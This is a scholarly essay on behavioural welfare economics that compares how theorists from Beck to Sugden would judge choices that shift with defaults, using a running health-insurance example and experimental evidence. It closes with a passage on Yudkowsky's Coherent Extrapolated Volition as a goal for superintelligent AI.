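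Gold costs $750 a year more on average, but with it Mary never has to pay $8,000 in a single year. Reasonable people could choose either plan. Suppose also that Mary has studied this table and still prefers whichever plan she already has.

### Attitudes that fit together

Infante and colleagues had argued that purification needs an inner rational agent, a hidden reasoner who produces consistent preferences. Beck replies that this follows only from a procedural view of rationality, on which an attitude is rational if the person reached it by reasoning correctly. He prefers a structural view, taken mainly from the philosopher John Broome, on which a person is rational if her attitudes fit together, however she came by them. She may have reasoned her way to them, had them all along, or listened to a friend who pointed out a mismatch.

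The two views can disagree. Beck imagines an eccentric billionaire who will pay you to believe p, that if p then q, and that q is false. The money would let you save humanity. Correct deliberation might then lead you to hold all three beliefs, though there would still be something irrational about the combination.

One of Broome's requirements concerns means and ends. If a person intends to buy an apple, believes that this involves going to the market, and believes that going is up to her, then she must also intend to go. Beck defines a person's purified preferences as those of a version of her who meets all such requirements and whose attitudes are otherwise as close as possible to her own. Hausman's sugar eater intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is hers, but she intends to take the cake. Replacing that one intention makes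 her attitudes consistent, so purifying her preferences doesn't require finding a better reasoner inside her.

Beck says two challenges remain. The first is that the more coherent sugar eater does not exist, so it is unclear why satisfying her preferences would benefit the real one. He answers by adopting Hausman's view that preferences are evidence of welfare. If fruit is good for the coherent eater, and she differs from the real one only in being coherent, then fruit is probably good for the real one too. Beck finds this principle plausible but admits that it needs more testing.

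The second challenge is that several equally small changes might each make a person coherent. The sugar eater would also become coherent if she gave up her intention to stay healthy. Beck chooses between the changes by appealing to the common belief that health is generally good for people. He otherwise gives this belief little weight, and would let a coherent preference for cake prevail.

But Beck needs the tie-breaker to say whether the sugar eater's purified preference is for fruit or for cake, and the tie-breaker comes from other people's experience of what makes life go well. He can accept this because he only wants evidence about her welfare. It would be harder for Thaler and Sunstein to accept, because they promised to go by the eater's own judgement.

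Mary's attitudes contain no inconsistency to remove. Broome's requirement applies to attitudes that a person has at the same time, and Mary never prefers both plans at once. Before she enrols she has no ranking, and adding either ranking would be an equally small change. Common beliefs don't favour either one, because having money and being safe from large bills are both good. Beck's account would help only if she had some further goal. For example, if she firmly intended never to spend more than $6,000 a year on health, her attitudes would conflict for as long as she stayed in Bronze.

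Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the more ambitious claim that satisfying a person's informed preferences is what makes her better off. He requires these preferences to be reasonably consistent and based on accurate information, but he sets no condition on how she formed them, so he doesn't need an inner rational agent either. He also thinks critics exaggerate how hard such preferences are to find. Economists can ask factual questions to check whether people understand their options, and track their eye movements to see which options they look at. People who choose A over B, B over C, and C over A are often willing to revise their choices once they notice the inconsistency.

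Fumagalli supports his two conditions by arguing that people tend to do better when they satisfy informed and consistent preferences. This seems right about ignorance and about circular choices, which can cost a person money. But Mary is well informed, and her preferences are consistent at any given time, whichever plan she has. Her preference for Bronze meets Fumagalli's conditions, and her preference for Gold would have met them too.

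*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) makes a narrower proposal, which is to look at whether a person's choices over time stick to plans that express her values. This suits someone who has resolved to eat less cake and admits to failing, but it doesn't apply to Mary, who has made no plan that she is failing to keep.

### Misunderstood options

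Bernheim and Rangel had set aside choices that rest on a mistake, then ranked one option above another only if a person never chooses the second when the first is available. In a 2016 paper, Bernheim explained more fully what counts as a mistake. He distinguished direct judgements, about what a person wants for its own sake, from indirect judgements, about how to get it. Sunstein retells his example of Norma, who prefers apples to pears. She has to choose between a red box and a yellow one, and the red box she picks contains a pear. Bernheim would defer to her direct judgement that she prefers apples, but not to her choice of the red box, which rested on a mistaken indirect judgement.

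Bernheim sets two conditions for calling a choice a mistake, as Thoma (2020) explains in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. The chooser must have understood her options in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and she would have chosen differently had she understood them correctly. Because of the second condition, picking the right option for the wrong reason does not count as a mistake. Neither condition refers to a hidden ranking, and Bernheim believes that people often form an overall view of their options only when they have to choose.

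Mary's employer could apply this test with a short quiz. Suppose she is in Bronze and thinks she would have to pay only the first $1,000 of her bills. If she would switch on learning the truth, her choice of Bronze was a mistake. Now suppose she has studied the table, gets every answer right, and keeps whichever plan she has. Both of her choices count because neither rests on a misunderstanding. They conflict, so neither plan ranks above the other.

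The employer can still learn something about prices from Bernheim's method. Suppose Mary would pay up to $1,000 a year extra for Gold if Bronze were her default, but would give up Gold only to save at least $2,500 a year if Gold were her default. The plans differ in price by $2,000, so she keeps whichever plan she is given. If the difference were $3,000, she would choose Bronze under either default, and if it were $800, she would choose Gold. Fumagalli cites bounds of this kind as a reason to think that economists can sometimes draw conclusions from conflicting choices.

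Sunstein doubts that Bernheim can rely so heavily on the distinction between direct and indirect judgements. Norma probably wants the apple because she thinks it tastes better or is better for her, and she could be wrong about either. Her liking for apples then looks like an indirect judgement about how to have a good snack, which may itself be a means to a good day or a good life. If only the wish for a good life counts as direct, almost every real choice is open to correction, but if a liking for apples also counts, Bernheim has to defer to judgements that may rest on bad predictions. Mary's fear of an $8,000 year could be one such judgement if she overestimates how much it would upset her.

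Sugden had a different objection, which Thoma phrases as a question: if people's choices depend on context, why should a measure of their welfare be independent of it? Sugden suspected that Bernheim and Rangel still relied on the inner rational agent, but with an incomplete preference ranking.

Thoma's reply starts with a dilemma for anyone who believes in latent preferences. If these are real mental states that people fail to act on, then everyone who makes the choices Allais described is weak-willed, which is hard to believe. If they are only what people would prefer in better circumstances, they may have little to do with what people want now. A woman would have no wish to read and learn if she already knew everything in print, but we can't infer from this whether reading would serve her as she is.

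Thoma avoids the dilemma by applying the standard to the desires from which people form their preferences. Mary wants money for other things and protection from large bills. These desires stay the same whichever plan is the default, but they are vague, and there may be several permissible ways to weigh them. If Mary chose Gold under both defaults, we could infer that Gold serves her desires better. Since her choice follows the default, we should infer that her desires do not determine which plan is better for her. Neither choice is an error, and there is no further fact about which plan is better for her employer to discover.

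This seems to me the best explanation of why the display can matter to someone who has misunderstood nothing. But it depends on treating consistent choices as a sign of clear desires, and choices can be consistent for other reasons. If every brochure Mary has seen focuses on families ruined by hospital bills, the brochures may lead her to choose Gold under both defaults. An economist who had only seen her choose after reading them would conclude that Gold was unambiguously better for her.

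Thoma thinks this approach is nearly as anti-paternalist as most economists would like. It defers to people about their ends and overrules them only when they have clearly mistaken the means. But she acknowledges a difficulty for anyone who defers to people out of respect for their autonomy. Someone who would let people pursue ends that are bad for them has no obvious reason to correct their mistakes about means.

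### Preferences that are still forming

Mary's desires may change as well. After a few years in Gold, she might come to dread medical bills that would not have worried her before. The economists Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo emphasise that people are often still forming their preferences, which is a problem for any method that uses a fixed set of attitudes as its standard.

Rizzo and Glen Whitman had made a similar criticism of behavioural welfare economists. If people construct their preferences as they choose, economists have no independent preferences by which to call the choices deficient. Thoma answers that people's underlying desires could also serve as a standard. That is a good answer if the desires are more settled than the preferences, but they may not be for a young employee who has never had a serious illness or a large bill.

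The employer may still be able to help an employee like this. If Mary will find out what she wants from health insurance partly by having some, being able to switch plans easily next year may matter more than which plan she starts with. But this assumes that she would be learning something about herself. If she would come to like whichever plan she had, she would not learn from a year in Gold whether she should have chosen Bronze.

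### A presumption that regulators can overturn

After criticising Bernheim's distinction, Sunstein offers regulators a "working presumption" that does not depend on it. Outsiders should presume that a person knows best what is good for her if she has enough information and biases do not distort her choice too much. To apply this, he would look at what people choose when they are informed, attentive and unbiased, and when they must choose actively.

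Mary's employer could apply this by showing the table of costs to a group of employees and requiring each to pick a plan. If 70 percent picked Bronze, Sunstein would have at least some reason to favour Bronze as the default.

However, the judgement would be that of Mary's colleagues, some of whom may be younger or richer than she is. The form they fill in also has to present the plans in some way, and one that begins with the cost of a bad year may well attract more people to Gold than one that begins with the average, though neither contains false information. Sunstein distrusts passive choices because they may result from inertia. But Mary might keep her plan because she sees no good reason to prefer the other, and he and his critics disagree about precisely this question of whether to call that a bias.

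Sunstein thinks regulators may overrule even informed and unbiased choices if they would make a person's life go badly on any reasonable view of a good life, for example by making it painful, brutal or short. He does not say which theory of welfare is correct. He rejects the view that only the quality of experience matters, giving the example of a professional tennis player who doesn't much enjoy tennis but wants to see how good she can get. He also thinks that lists of objective goods make too little allowance for differences between people, and that preferences can rest on ignorance or bias. He hopes that people who disagree about welfare can still agree on the presumption.

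Sunstein expects regulators to overturn the presumption rarely, because he thinks a very wide range of lives are good. They would have no grounds to overturn it in Mary's case, since neither health plan would ruin her life. In other cases, his proposal allows more interference than *Nudge* promised, because a regulator could overrule a smoker who was well informed, showed no identifiable bias and wanted to go on smoking.

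### Rules of thumb about what is good for people

Hausman argued in 2016 that Thaler and Sunstein did not need to assume an inner rational agent. By 2022 he had come to agree that their standard commits them to that assumption, and he proposed keeping nudges without the standard.

Hausman replaces the hidden-preference standard with prudential rules of thumb, which are generalisations about what usually makes people better off. He needs three of them to justify putting fruit ahead of chocolate mousse: fruit is healthier, it is good to be healthier, and mousse has no other generally important benefit. A cafeteria manager cannot know whether fruit is better for any particular customer, but Hausman thinks she does not need to, because anyone who wants the mousse can still have it. Since nobody has rigorously tested most of these generalisations, he considers them a questionable basis for coercion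 but good enough for a nudge.

This is no longer the person's own judgement, as Hausman acknowledges. He thinks a nudge is justified because it typically makes people better off, "whether or not the agents see it that way", and that their approval is at most evidence that it does. He still counts some choices as mistakes by the standard of the person's own preferences, such as Gertrude's in *Hamlet* when she drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. But he does not think we can treat a second helping of mousse in the same way, because the diner knows what is in it.

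Sugden asked how such rules can justify a policy without some account of what well-being is. Hausman grants that the rules will not satisfy a philosopher, but answers that a policymaker needs only premises that nobody seriously disputes. People might well dispute the third premise, though. Jane, the cafeteria customer who loves sweet food and has no wish to live to a great age, would say that the mousse's taste is an important benefit and outweighs the rest. Hausman can reply that most people are not like Jane, but then his case for the nudge depends on how many people are like her.

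The rules of thumb don't settle which plan is better for Mary. Gold would protect her from large bills, but Bronze would save her $2,000 in most years, and both benefits are generally important. If Gold cost $7,500 instead of $4,000, Mary would pay $7,500 in a good year and $8,500 in a bad one, more than Bronze would cost her in either. Hausman could then tell the employer to make Bronze the default even if Mary, once in Gold, said she was happy there. Bernheim could not if Mary understood the figures and still kept whichever plan she was in.

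### Opportunities instead of outcomes

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden gives up ranking options for people at all. The criterion he proposes, as Thoma describes it, ranks only sets of options. If set A contains everything in set B and something more, then A is better for the person who has to choose:

A ⊃ B implies that A is better than B.

Mary is therefore better off with a choice between Bronze and Gold than with Gold alone. The criterion does not rank a choice between Bronze and Gold against a choice between Bronze and some third plan, because neither set of options contains the other. As long as she can switch freely, changing the default leaves her with the same set, so the criterion does not favour either default.

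Welfare economists usually write as if they were advising a planner who wants to do good. Sugden instead addresses the citizens themselves, because he belongs to the social contract tradition, in which rules and institutions must be justifiable to each person who lives under them. He can show Mary that it is in her interest to be able to choose between Gold and Bronze, whatever she turns out to want, though he cannot show her that Gold is better for her. He regards her as responsible for all her choices, past and future, even those she would not make today.

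More options are not always welcome. The shopper who buys strawberry jam when there are two flavours buys nothing when there are thirty. Ted, who wishes he could stop smoking, might be glad if the corner shop no longer sold cigarettes, yet by this criterion he would have lost something. Sugden can answer that few people ask for such restrictions, as he did when he cited the small number of gamblers who lock their own accounts, but even if that is true, it does not help those who do want them.

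Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, also worry that the opportunity criterion does not distinguish between sales methods that leave the customer's options unchanged. A baker who puts her nicest desserts in the window seems to be doing nothing wrong, but a supermarket that scents the air to change its customers' moods seems closer to manipulation.

Thoma questions whether Sugden needed to adopt the opportunity criterion. If vague desires explain why people's choices vary with context, economists can still rank options wherever a person's choices stay the same across contexts, and admit that they cannot rank the others. Her argument removes one reason for adopting the opportunity criterion, but someone who objects to all paternalism, including paternalism about means, might still prefer it.

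### Why the verdicts differ

Guilhem Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev trace these disagreements to three values that economists hold, often without stating them. Lecouteux was one of the three critics who described the inner rational agent in 2016.

The first is normative individualism. Gold can be better for Mary than Bronze only if she would choose it in some context, and it must be better if she would choose it in every context. The second is normative context-independence, which means that what is better for her doesn't change with the context. The third is consumer sovereignty, which means that whatever she chooses in a given context is better for her in that context.

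Traditional welfare economists could accept consumer sovereignty, context-independence and individualism together because they assumed that people's choices do not vary with the context. But Mary chooses whichever plan is the default, so consumer sovereignty implies that Bronze is better for her when Bronze is the default and Gold is better when Gold is. Context-independence implies that either one plan is better under both defaults or neither plan is better. Individualism doesn't resolve this conflict, because she chooses each plan in some context.

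Lecouteux and Mitrouchev read Thaler and Sunstein as keeping context-independence and giving up consumer sovereignty, and Sugden as doing the reverse. Bernheim and Rangel keep both by not ranking options when a person's choices conflict. Hausman's rules of thumb could violate even individualism if an employer applied them to someone who would choose the $7,500 Gold plan under every default.

The paper also describes an approach by Glenn Harrison and Don Ross that would give Mary's employer a definite answer. They estimate a person's attitude to risk from simple gambles in a laboratory, then use it to judge that person's insurance choices. If the gambles implied that Mary would pay no more than $400 a year, on average, to exchange the risk in Bronze for the smaller risk in Gold, then Gold at $750 would be a bad buy. Harrison and Ross see themselves as consultants whose clients have agreed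 to this, and Mary might agree too. They assume that context affects choices less in a laboratory, but it also affected choices in the mug experiment, where students put a higher value on a mug if they already owned it.

The table below sets the positions side by side. In both cases, Mary understands the figures and keeps whichever plan she has.

| Position | Gold costs $4,000 | Gold costs $7,500 |
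|---|---|---|
| Beck | No verdict | Bronze, if she also intends to keep her costs down |
| Bernheim and Thoma | Neither plan ranks above the other | Neither plan ranks above the other |
| Sunstein | Whichever plan informed employees actively choose | Very probably Bronze |
| Hausman | No verdict | Bronze |
| Sugden | Either default, if she can switch freely | Either default, if she can switch freely |
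| Harrison and Ross | Whichever plan suits her measured attitude to risk | Bronze |

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev think that individualism is the value most worth keeping, and that economists who start from a definition of welfare are likely to violate it. But they think Sugden goes too far in leaving no room for error. They propose "consumer autonomy", a weaker form of consumer sovereignty meant to respect people's choices while allowing that some of those choices are mistaken.

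One of their complaints about Sugden suggests how this might work. They worry about cases where people would choose differently if they knew what had influenced them. Mary's employer could tell her that she has Gold only because it was the default, and that she would have been just as pleased with Bronze. If she then wanted to reconsider, he would have a reason to doubt that her first choice was really hers. If she did not, he would have no such reason, and he would still not know which plan to make the default for the next employee like her.

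## What people choose when informed, reminded or asked to reconsider (2001–2026)

How often people have a stable view of what they really want is largely an empirical question. To investigate it, some economists have studied people whose choices do not change with framing, or people who know more than the average shopper. Others have shown people their own contradictions, or offered them ways to restrict their future choices.

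### Employees who ignore the default

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start from people who would choose the same thing under either frame. If an employee would make the same choice about joining a pension plan whether or not joining is the default, they infer that she wants what she chose. If she would go along with either default, they infer nothing about her preference from her choice.

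Each employee usually faces only one default, so nobody can observe what she would have done under the other. Goldin and Reck get round this by comparing groups. Someone who fills in a form to join would presumably also have stayed in if the company had enrolled her automatically. Someone who opts out of automatic enrolment would presumably not have filled in a form to join. So the share who join when they must opt in is the share who would always join, and the share who leave when they must opt out is the share who never would. If Y₀ is the share of employees in the plan under opt-in and Y₁ the share under opt-out, then among people who ignore the default, the share who want to join is

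Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁).

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k) plan in April 1998. Among employees who had been there for 3 to 15 months, 37 percent of those hired in the year before the change were in the plan, compared with 86 percent of those hired in the year after it.

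The 37 percent figure is probably too low for this purpose. Those employees had become eligible for the plan only three months before the count, and a year later 49 percent of them had joined, so some who seemed to be following the default were merely slow. Goldin and Reck use 49.1 percent and 85.9 percent, based on data from the same company.

| | Madrian and Shea's early count | Goldin and Reck's figures |
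|---|---|---|
| Would always join | 37% | 49.1% |
| Would follow the default | 49% | 36.8% |
| Would never join | 14% | 14.1% |
| Share wanting to join, among those who ignore the default | 73% | 77.7% |

The method rests on four assumptions. First, the employees hired before and after the change must be alike, and Madrian and Shea show that they were broadly similar. Second, no employee would reject whichever option is the default. Third, the default must not change what employees prefer, as it might if they took it for advice. Madrian and Shea think many employees did take the default investment fund as advice. Goldin and Reck doubt that advice explains much of the effect on joining, because employees hired earlier did not move their contributions to the new default rate. Fourth, employees who make the same choice under either default must be choosing well. The method would wrongly count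 an employee as wanting to stay out if she did so under both defaults only because she could not resist spending the money.

We still don't know what the default-followers want. If all of them want to join, so does 85.9 percent of the workforce, and if none of them do, 49.1 percent does. To narrow this range, Goldin and Reck have to assume something about how the followers differ from their colleagues. Better-paid employees were more likely both to ignore the default and to want to join, which suggests that the followers are less keen to join. If each follower wants what consistent colleagues of the same pay, age, sex and race want, then 71 percent of followers and 75 percent of the workforce want to join. A model that assumes people follow the default when they have little at stake gives 56 percent of followers and 69 percent of the workforce.

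These results help Thaler and Sunstein less than they seem to. A default changes only what the followers do, so the finding that 78 percent of consistent choosers want a pension describes people the nudge does not affect. The estimates for the followers depend on the assumption that each of them has a preference to estimate, which Infante and colleagues deny. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that, for readers who think inconsistent choosers have no preference that should count, the analysis ends with the consistent choosers.

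There is a good argument for automatic enrolment that avoids the question. Under opt-in, 49 percent of employees have to fill in a form to get what they want, compared with only 14 percent under opt-out. This benefits people with settled preferences, whatever we think about people without them.

The company's default contribution, 3 percent of pay, does much worse. Only 4.4 percent of the employees hired before the change were contributing at that rate at the early count, against 65.1 percent of those hired after it. If we apply the formula to these figures and treat the choice as 3 percent or anything else, only about 11 percent of consistent choosers wanted the company's rate. Judging from Madrian and Shea's figures, about 12 percent of new employees would have joined at some other rate without the nudge, but settled at 3 percent because it was the default.

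Researchers could learn more about people who follow a default by weakening its influence. Goldin and Reck illustrate this with invented figures for a company that wants permission to use its customers' data. Suppose 40 percent of customers give permission when they have to opt in and 65 percent when they have to opt out. Then 75 percent would make the same choice under either default, and just over half of these consistent customers are willing to share. Now suppose the company simplifies the form and the figures become 45 and 50 percent. Another 20 percent of customers are now consistent, but the share who always give permission has risen by only 5 points, so only a quarter of the newly consistent customers are willing to share. A company could run the same test on its pension plan by making it easier for a random group of employees to switch. It could then learn what employees want if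 they follow the default because switching is a nuisance, but the test would not help with Mary, who keeps whichever health plan she has even after studying the costs.

### Shoppers who know more

Another approach uses well-informed people as a benchmark for everyone else. In the 2015 paper *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bart Bronnenberg and three co-authors looked at purchases of headache remedies, where a shop's own brand contains the same active ingredient as the famous one and costs less. The average shopper bought the famous brand 26 percent of the time, compared with only 9 percent for pharmacists.

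This gap is hard to explain unless many shoppers are making a mistake. But Infante and colleagues could accept this explanation, as they did for household energy, because the products are equivalent. Bronnenberg and his co-authors concluded that mistakes explain much less of what people pay for branded food and drink, where taste matters more.

Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky, also writing in 2015, informed the shoppers themselves. In an online experiment, people chose between an energy-saving light bulb and an old-fashioned one at various prices. Some then learned what each bulb would cost to run, and everyone chose again. The information raised what people would pay for the energy-saving bulb by a little over two dollars on average. Many still preferred the old bulb, and Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that the mistakes they had found could justify a moderate subsidy but not a ban. Their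 comparison assumes that the informed choice is the right one, though not that shoppers share an expert's tastes. When people's choices vary with defaults or the order of a list, Goldin and Reck see little reason to believe that any frame leads people to the right choice.

In 2019 Allcott and Taubinsky, with Benjamin Lockwood, studied sugary drinks. They tested people's knowledge of nutrition, asked them whether they had these drinks more often than they should, and compared the answers with what their households bought. They estimated that the average American household would buy 31 to 37 percent less if its members knew as much as a nutritionist and had perfect self-control.

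The knowledge part of this estimate is open to doubt because people who become nutritionists may care more about their health to begin with. The self-control part bears directly on Sugden's objection because it relies on people's own admissions about a particular product, whereas Sunstein had asked only whether people had any self-control problem at all. The study therefore gives Thaler and Sunstein some of the evidence they lacked about diet. But this evidence is about an average, and Jane, who loves sweet food, might answer that she drinks exactly as much as she should.

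People sometimes have reasons for not acting on good information. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) mentions a study in which researchers helped Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, find their cheapest prescription-drug plan on the official website. Few wanted to switch, though an analyst who looked only at prices would have called staying a mistake. Some said that a relative had chosen their present plan, and others were satisfied with it and worried that a new one might turn out worse in some way they had not foreseen.

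### Showing people their own contradictions

Savage reversed one of his choices among Allais's gambles when he saw that his choices conflicted, but he already believed in the axioms. In the 1970s Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented ordinary people with the arguments for one of these axioms, and many still violated it. Economists mostly concluded that the violations were deliberate.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, re-examined the question with 110 participants, mainly students at Ohio State University. Participants first saw six rules of consistent choice, with coloured circles standing for lotteries. Under one rule, if you choose black from black, grey and white, you should also choose black from black and grey. For each rule, participants decided whether to have the rule determine a choice or to choose for themselves, knowing that real money might depend on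 the decision. Then they chose among actual lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people tend to break the rules when choosing among them. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave both unchanged.

About 85 percent of participants adopted each rule. To check that participants weren't simply agreeing with the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as always switching to grey when white disappears. Only about 10 percent adopted the opposites.

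Adopting a rule did not make people follow it. Those who had adopted one broke it 30 percent of the time, and those who had not broke it 24 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. There were 468 conflicts in all, and participants dealt with them as follows. (A few did something else, such as changing their choices and still breaking the rule.)

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
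|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same choice should get the same answer each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing an option you rejected should not matter | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Preferences should not go round in a circle | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Replacing a part that two lotteries share should not matter | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one should not matter | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
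| A lottery with better chances throughout should win | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The first two rows are good evidence for Thaler and Sunstein. Infante and colleagues had argued that an economist cannot infer an error merely because someone's choices change with context. Here the participants themselves treated such changes as errors in nearly four cases out of five. But these were choices between small gambles, and people may not want the same consistency in their meals. Someone who doesn't believe in being obsessive about her resolutions could endorse the rule for lotteries and still see nothing wrong with having cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday.

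The fifth row, the independence axiom, is the rule that the Allais choices violate, and it matters most for methods that correct people's answers to fit expected utility theory. Participants changed their choices to fit this axiom in only a third of conflicts, so an analyst who always makes that change for them will often make one they would not make themselves. Some may not have understood the conflict, since the three rules people most often left broken were the three that involve combining lotteries. Others may have been tired. Participants left 31 percent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40 percent at the last, though that difference is not statistically clear.

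Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested the independence axiom on 500 people online, with less encouraging results. Three quarters adopted the axiom and one quarter adopted its opposite. When participants' choices conflicted with the axiom, they changed them to fit it 31 percent of the time, and they revised choices that conflicted with its opposite at the same rate. Some revisions therefore seem to come from inattention or from a general willingness to follow a rule after adopting it.

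The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their lottery choices as to drop the axiom (36 percent against 17), while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27 percent against 30). If careful reflection led people to expected utility theory, we would expect the reverse. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading too much into a correlation, but this one does not support the idea that the inner rational agent can be found in the most reflective people.

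### Discovery or construction

A person who revises a choice may be discovering what she wanted all along or making up her mind for the first time. Thaler and Sunstein's standard works only if she is discovering what she already wanted. If she is making up her mind, a different conversation might have led her to a different answer.

An experiment by Benjamin and colleagues helps to tell these apart because many of the participants did it twice. The researchers asked 596 Cornell University students to make imaginary investments that would determine how much they had to spend each year in retirement. The students saw the same investments described in seven ways. If a student's choices differed between two descriptions, the researchers showed her both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify choosing differently. They also asked about pairs of choices that already agreed,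 to see whether the question alone would make people change their answers. The researchers invited 275 students back two to four weeks later, and 237 repeated the experiment.

When their choices conflicted, these 237 students revised them to agree in 46 percent of cases, but they changed choices that already agreed in only 2 percent of cases. Inconsistency between descriptions fell from 22 percent at the start of the first session to 8 percent at the end of the second, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. Circular preferences also fell, from 38 percent of the possible cases to 5 percent, even though more than half the students had said they could imagine having such preferences.

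One kind of inconsistency did not decline. The students still let their choices depend on what might have happened but had not, perhaps because they expected to feel regret. Sugden has long defended regret as a reasonable thing to care about, and the students seem to agree with him.

The researchers asked the 275 students in the later group why they had changed their answers. Among those who came back, 46 percent of the replies were "I made a mistake when I first chose", which suggests that the students had discovered preferences they already held. In another 38 percent, students said that answering all the questions had "made me change what I want", which suggests that they had constructed new ones. People may not know which of these happened to them, so comparing their answers across the two sessions is a better test. If the students were uncovering settled preferences, their final answers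 in the two sessions should have agreed much more closely than their first answers did.

Reconsidering only slightly increased how often students' answers matched across sessions a few weeks apart, from 68.1 percent for their first answers to 72.2 percent for their final ones. Benjamin and colleagues take the rise as a sign that students were moving towards the same preferences in both sessions, and chance is very unlikely to explain it. But although reconsidering made the students much more consistent within each session, removing more than 60 percent of the inconsistencies between descriptions, it removed only about 13 percent of the disagreement between sessions. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, which could justify some of the changes in their choices. Among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5 to 77.7 percent, so most of the disagreement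 remained.

In this experiment, Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic shift towards more or less risk when students reconsidered their choices, so a pension provider could not have used the results to argue that people would take more risk if they thought harder. When students declined to rank options that they had earlier ranked in a circle, the most common reason, at 46 percent, was that they did not know what they preferred. Only 15 percent said that the options were equally good. Infante and colleagues had argued that even a perfect reasoner might have gaps in his preferences, and these students reported something very similar.

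Both experiments assume that the later choice is the better one because the person now has more information. That seems reasonable for abstract gambles that people consider calmly, but it would be strange to assume it about the Amsterdam office workers, who ordered fruit and then switched to chocolate when the snacks arrived. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that temptation can lead people to revise in the wrong direction. But then someone has to decide which revisions count, and the original dispute about cake and fruit was over how to decide that.

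Research on these questions is at an early stage. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) finds only a handful of experiments since 2010 on whether people regard their violations of the axioms as mistakes, and notes that all of them involve some kind of "education" or "preaching". Varaine and co-authors have set out to replicate Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, with more attention to differences between the axioms. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* examines whether people's views about their own mistakes depend on how clearly they can see how the lotteries' outcomes are related. If they do, asking people to identify their errors will have the same problem as asking them to choose, because their answers will depend on how the options are presented.

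### Paying to restrict oneself

Sugden suspected that few people see themselves as acting against their own better judgement. One way to test this is to offer people a commitment contract, which penalises them if they fail to do what they say they want to do. Someone who expects to choose well has no reason to accept a penalty, so accepting one looks like an admission that she does not trust her future self.

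In a study that Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin published in 2006, a bank in the Philippines offered some customers a savings account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or balance they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28 percent accepted. In 2010 Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported on a contract for Filipino smokers, who paid money into an account for six months and lost it all if a urine test then showed that they had been smoking. Of the smokers offered the contract, 11 percent signed. Smokers who were offered it were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass a test than those who were not, and the difference remained after a year.

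These figures lie well below the 70 percent in Sunstein's survey and above the share of gamblers who lock their own accounts in a given week. They show that a minority of people fail by their own admission and that some of them benefit from help. For this minority, the "as judged by themselves" standard works as Thaler and Sunstein intended. But we cannot tell from the contracts how large the group is. A smoker who badly wants to quit may refuse because he expects to fail and lose his money, because he is overconfident and thinks he needs no help, or because he wants to keep his savings within reach for an emergency.

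Take-up can also be too high. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and four co-authors offered contracts to about 1,250 gym members. Many accepted a contract that penalised them for going too rarely, and they exercised more as a result. But about half of them also accepted a contract that penalised them for going too *often*. It is hard to believe that so many people struggle with both temptations. Some probably accepted without thinking carefully about what the contracts were worth, or because they felt they ought to say yes. Whether members accepted a contract also had little to do with separate measures of whether they had a self-control problem or believed they had one. When the researchers gave members information that made them more aware of such problems, demand for the contracts fell.

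Sugden had preferred devices like these to surveys. The gym study weakens his case as well as Sunstein's, since a person can apparently sign away money without clearly judging that she is failing. It also leaves the choice architect with a practical problem, because a contract applies only to the people who sign it, whereas a cafeteria director who moves the cake does so for every customer, including those who would never have signed.

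## Extrapolating people toward the selves they wish to be as a goal for AI (2004–2026)

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, that might know people in much greater detail than a cafeteria director knows the people whose choices she affects. He asked what goal its programmers should give it if they could choose any goal. He thought that choosing a good goal would be easier than designing a framework for the AI's goals that did not automatically lead to human extinction. But he did not want programmers to write their own moral principles into the AI, because those principles might be wrong and no one could correct them later. He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions.

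### The diamond in the wrong box

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Giving Fred box A because he asked for it would not really help him.

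This resembles Bernheim's case of Norma, who likes apples but picks a box with a pear in it. Infante and colleagues could accept both cases, because nothing suggests that Fred's wish for a diamond depends on how the boxes look.

Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Before he could say, Fred would need years of education and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible future Freds would probably write different programs, and wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of those people. Still, today's Fred has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never seen a paperclip.

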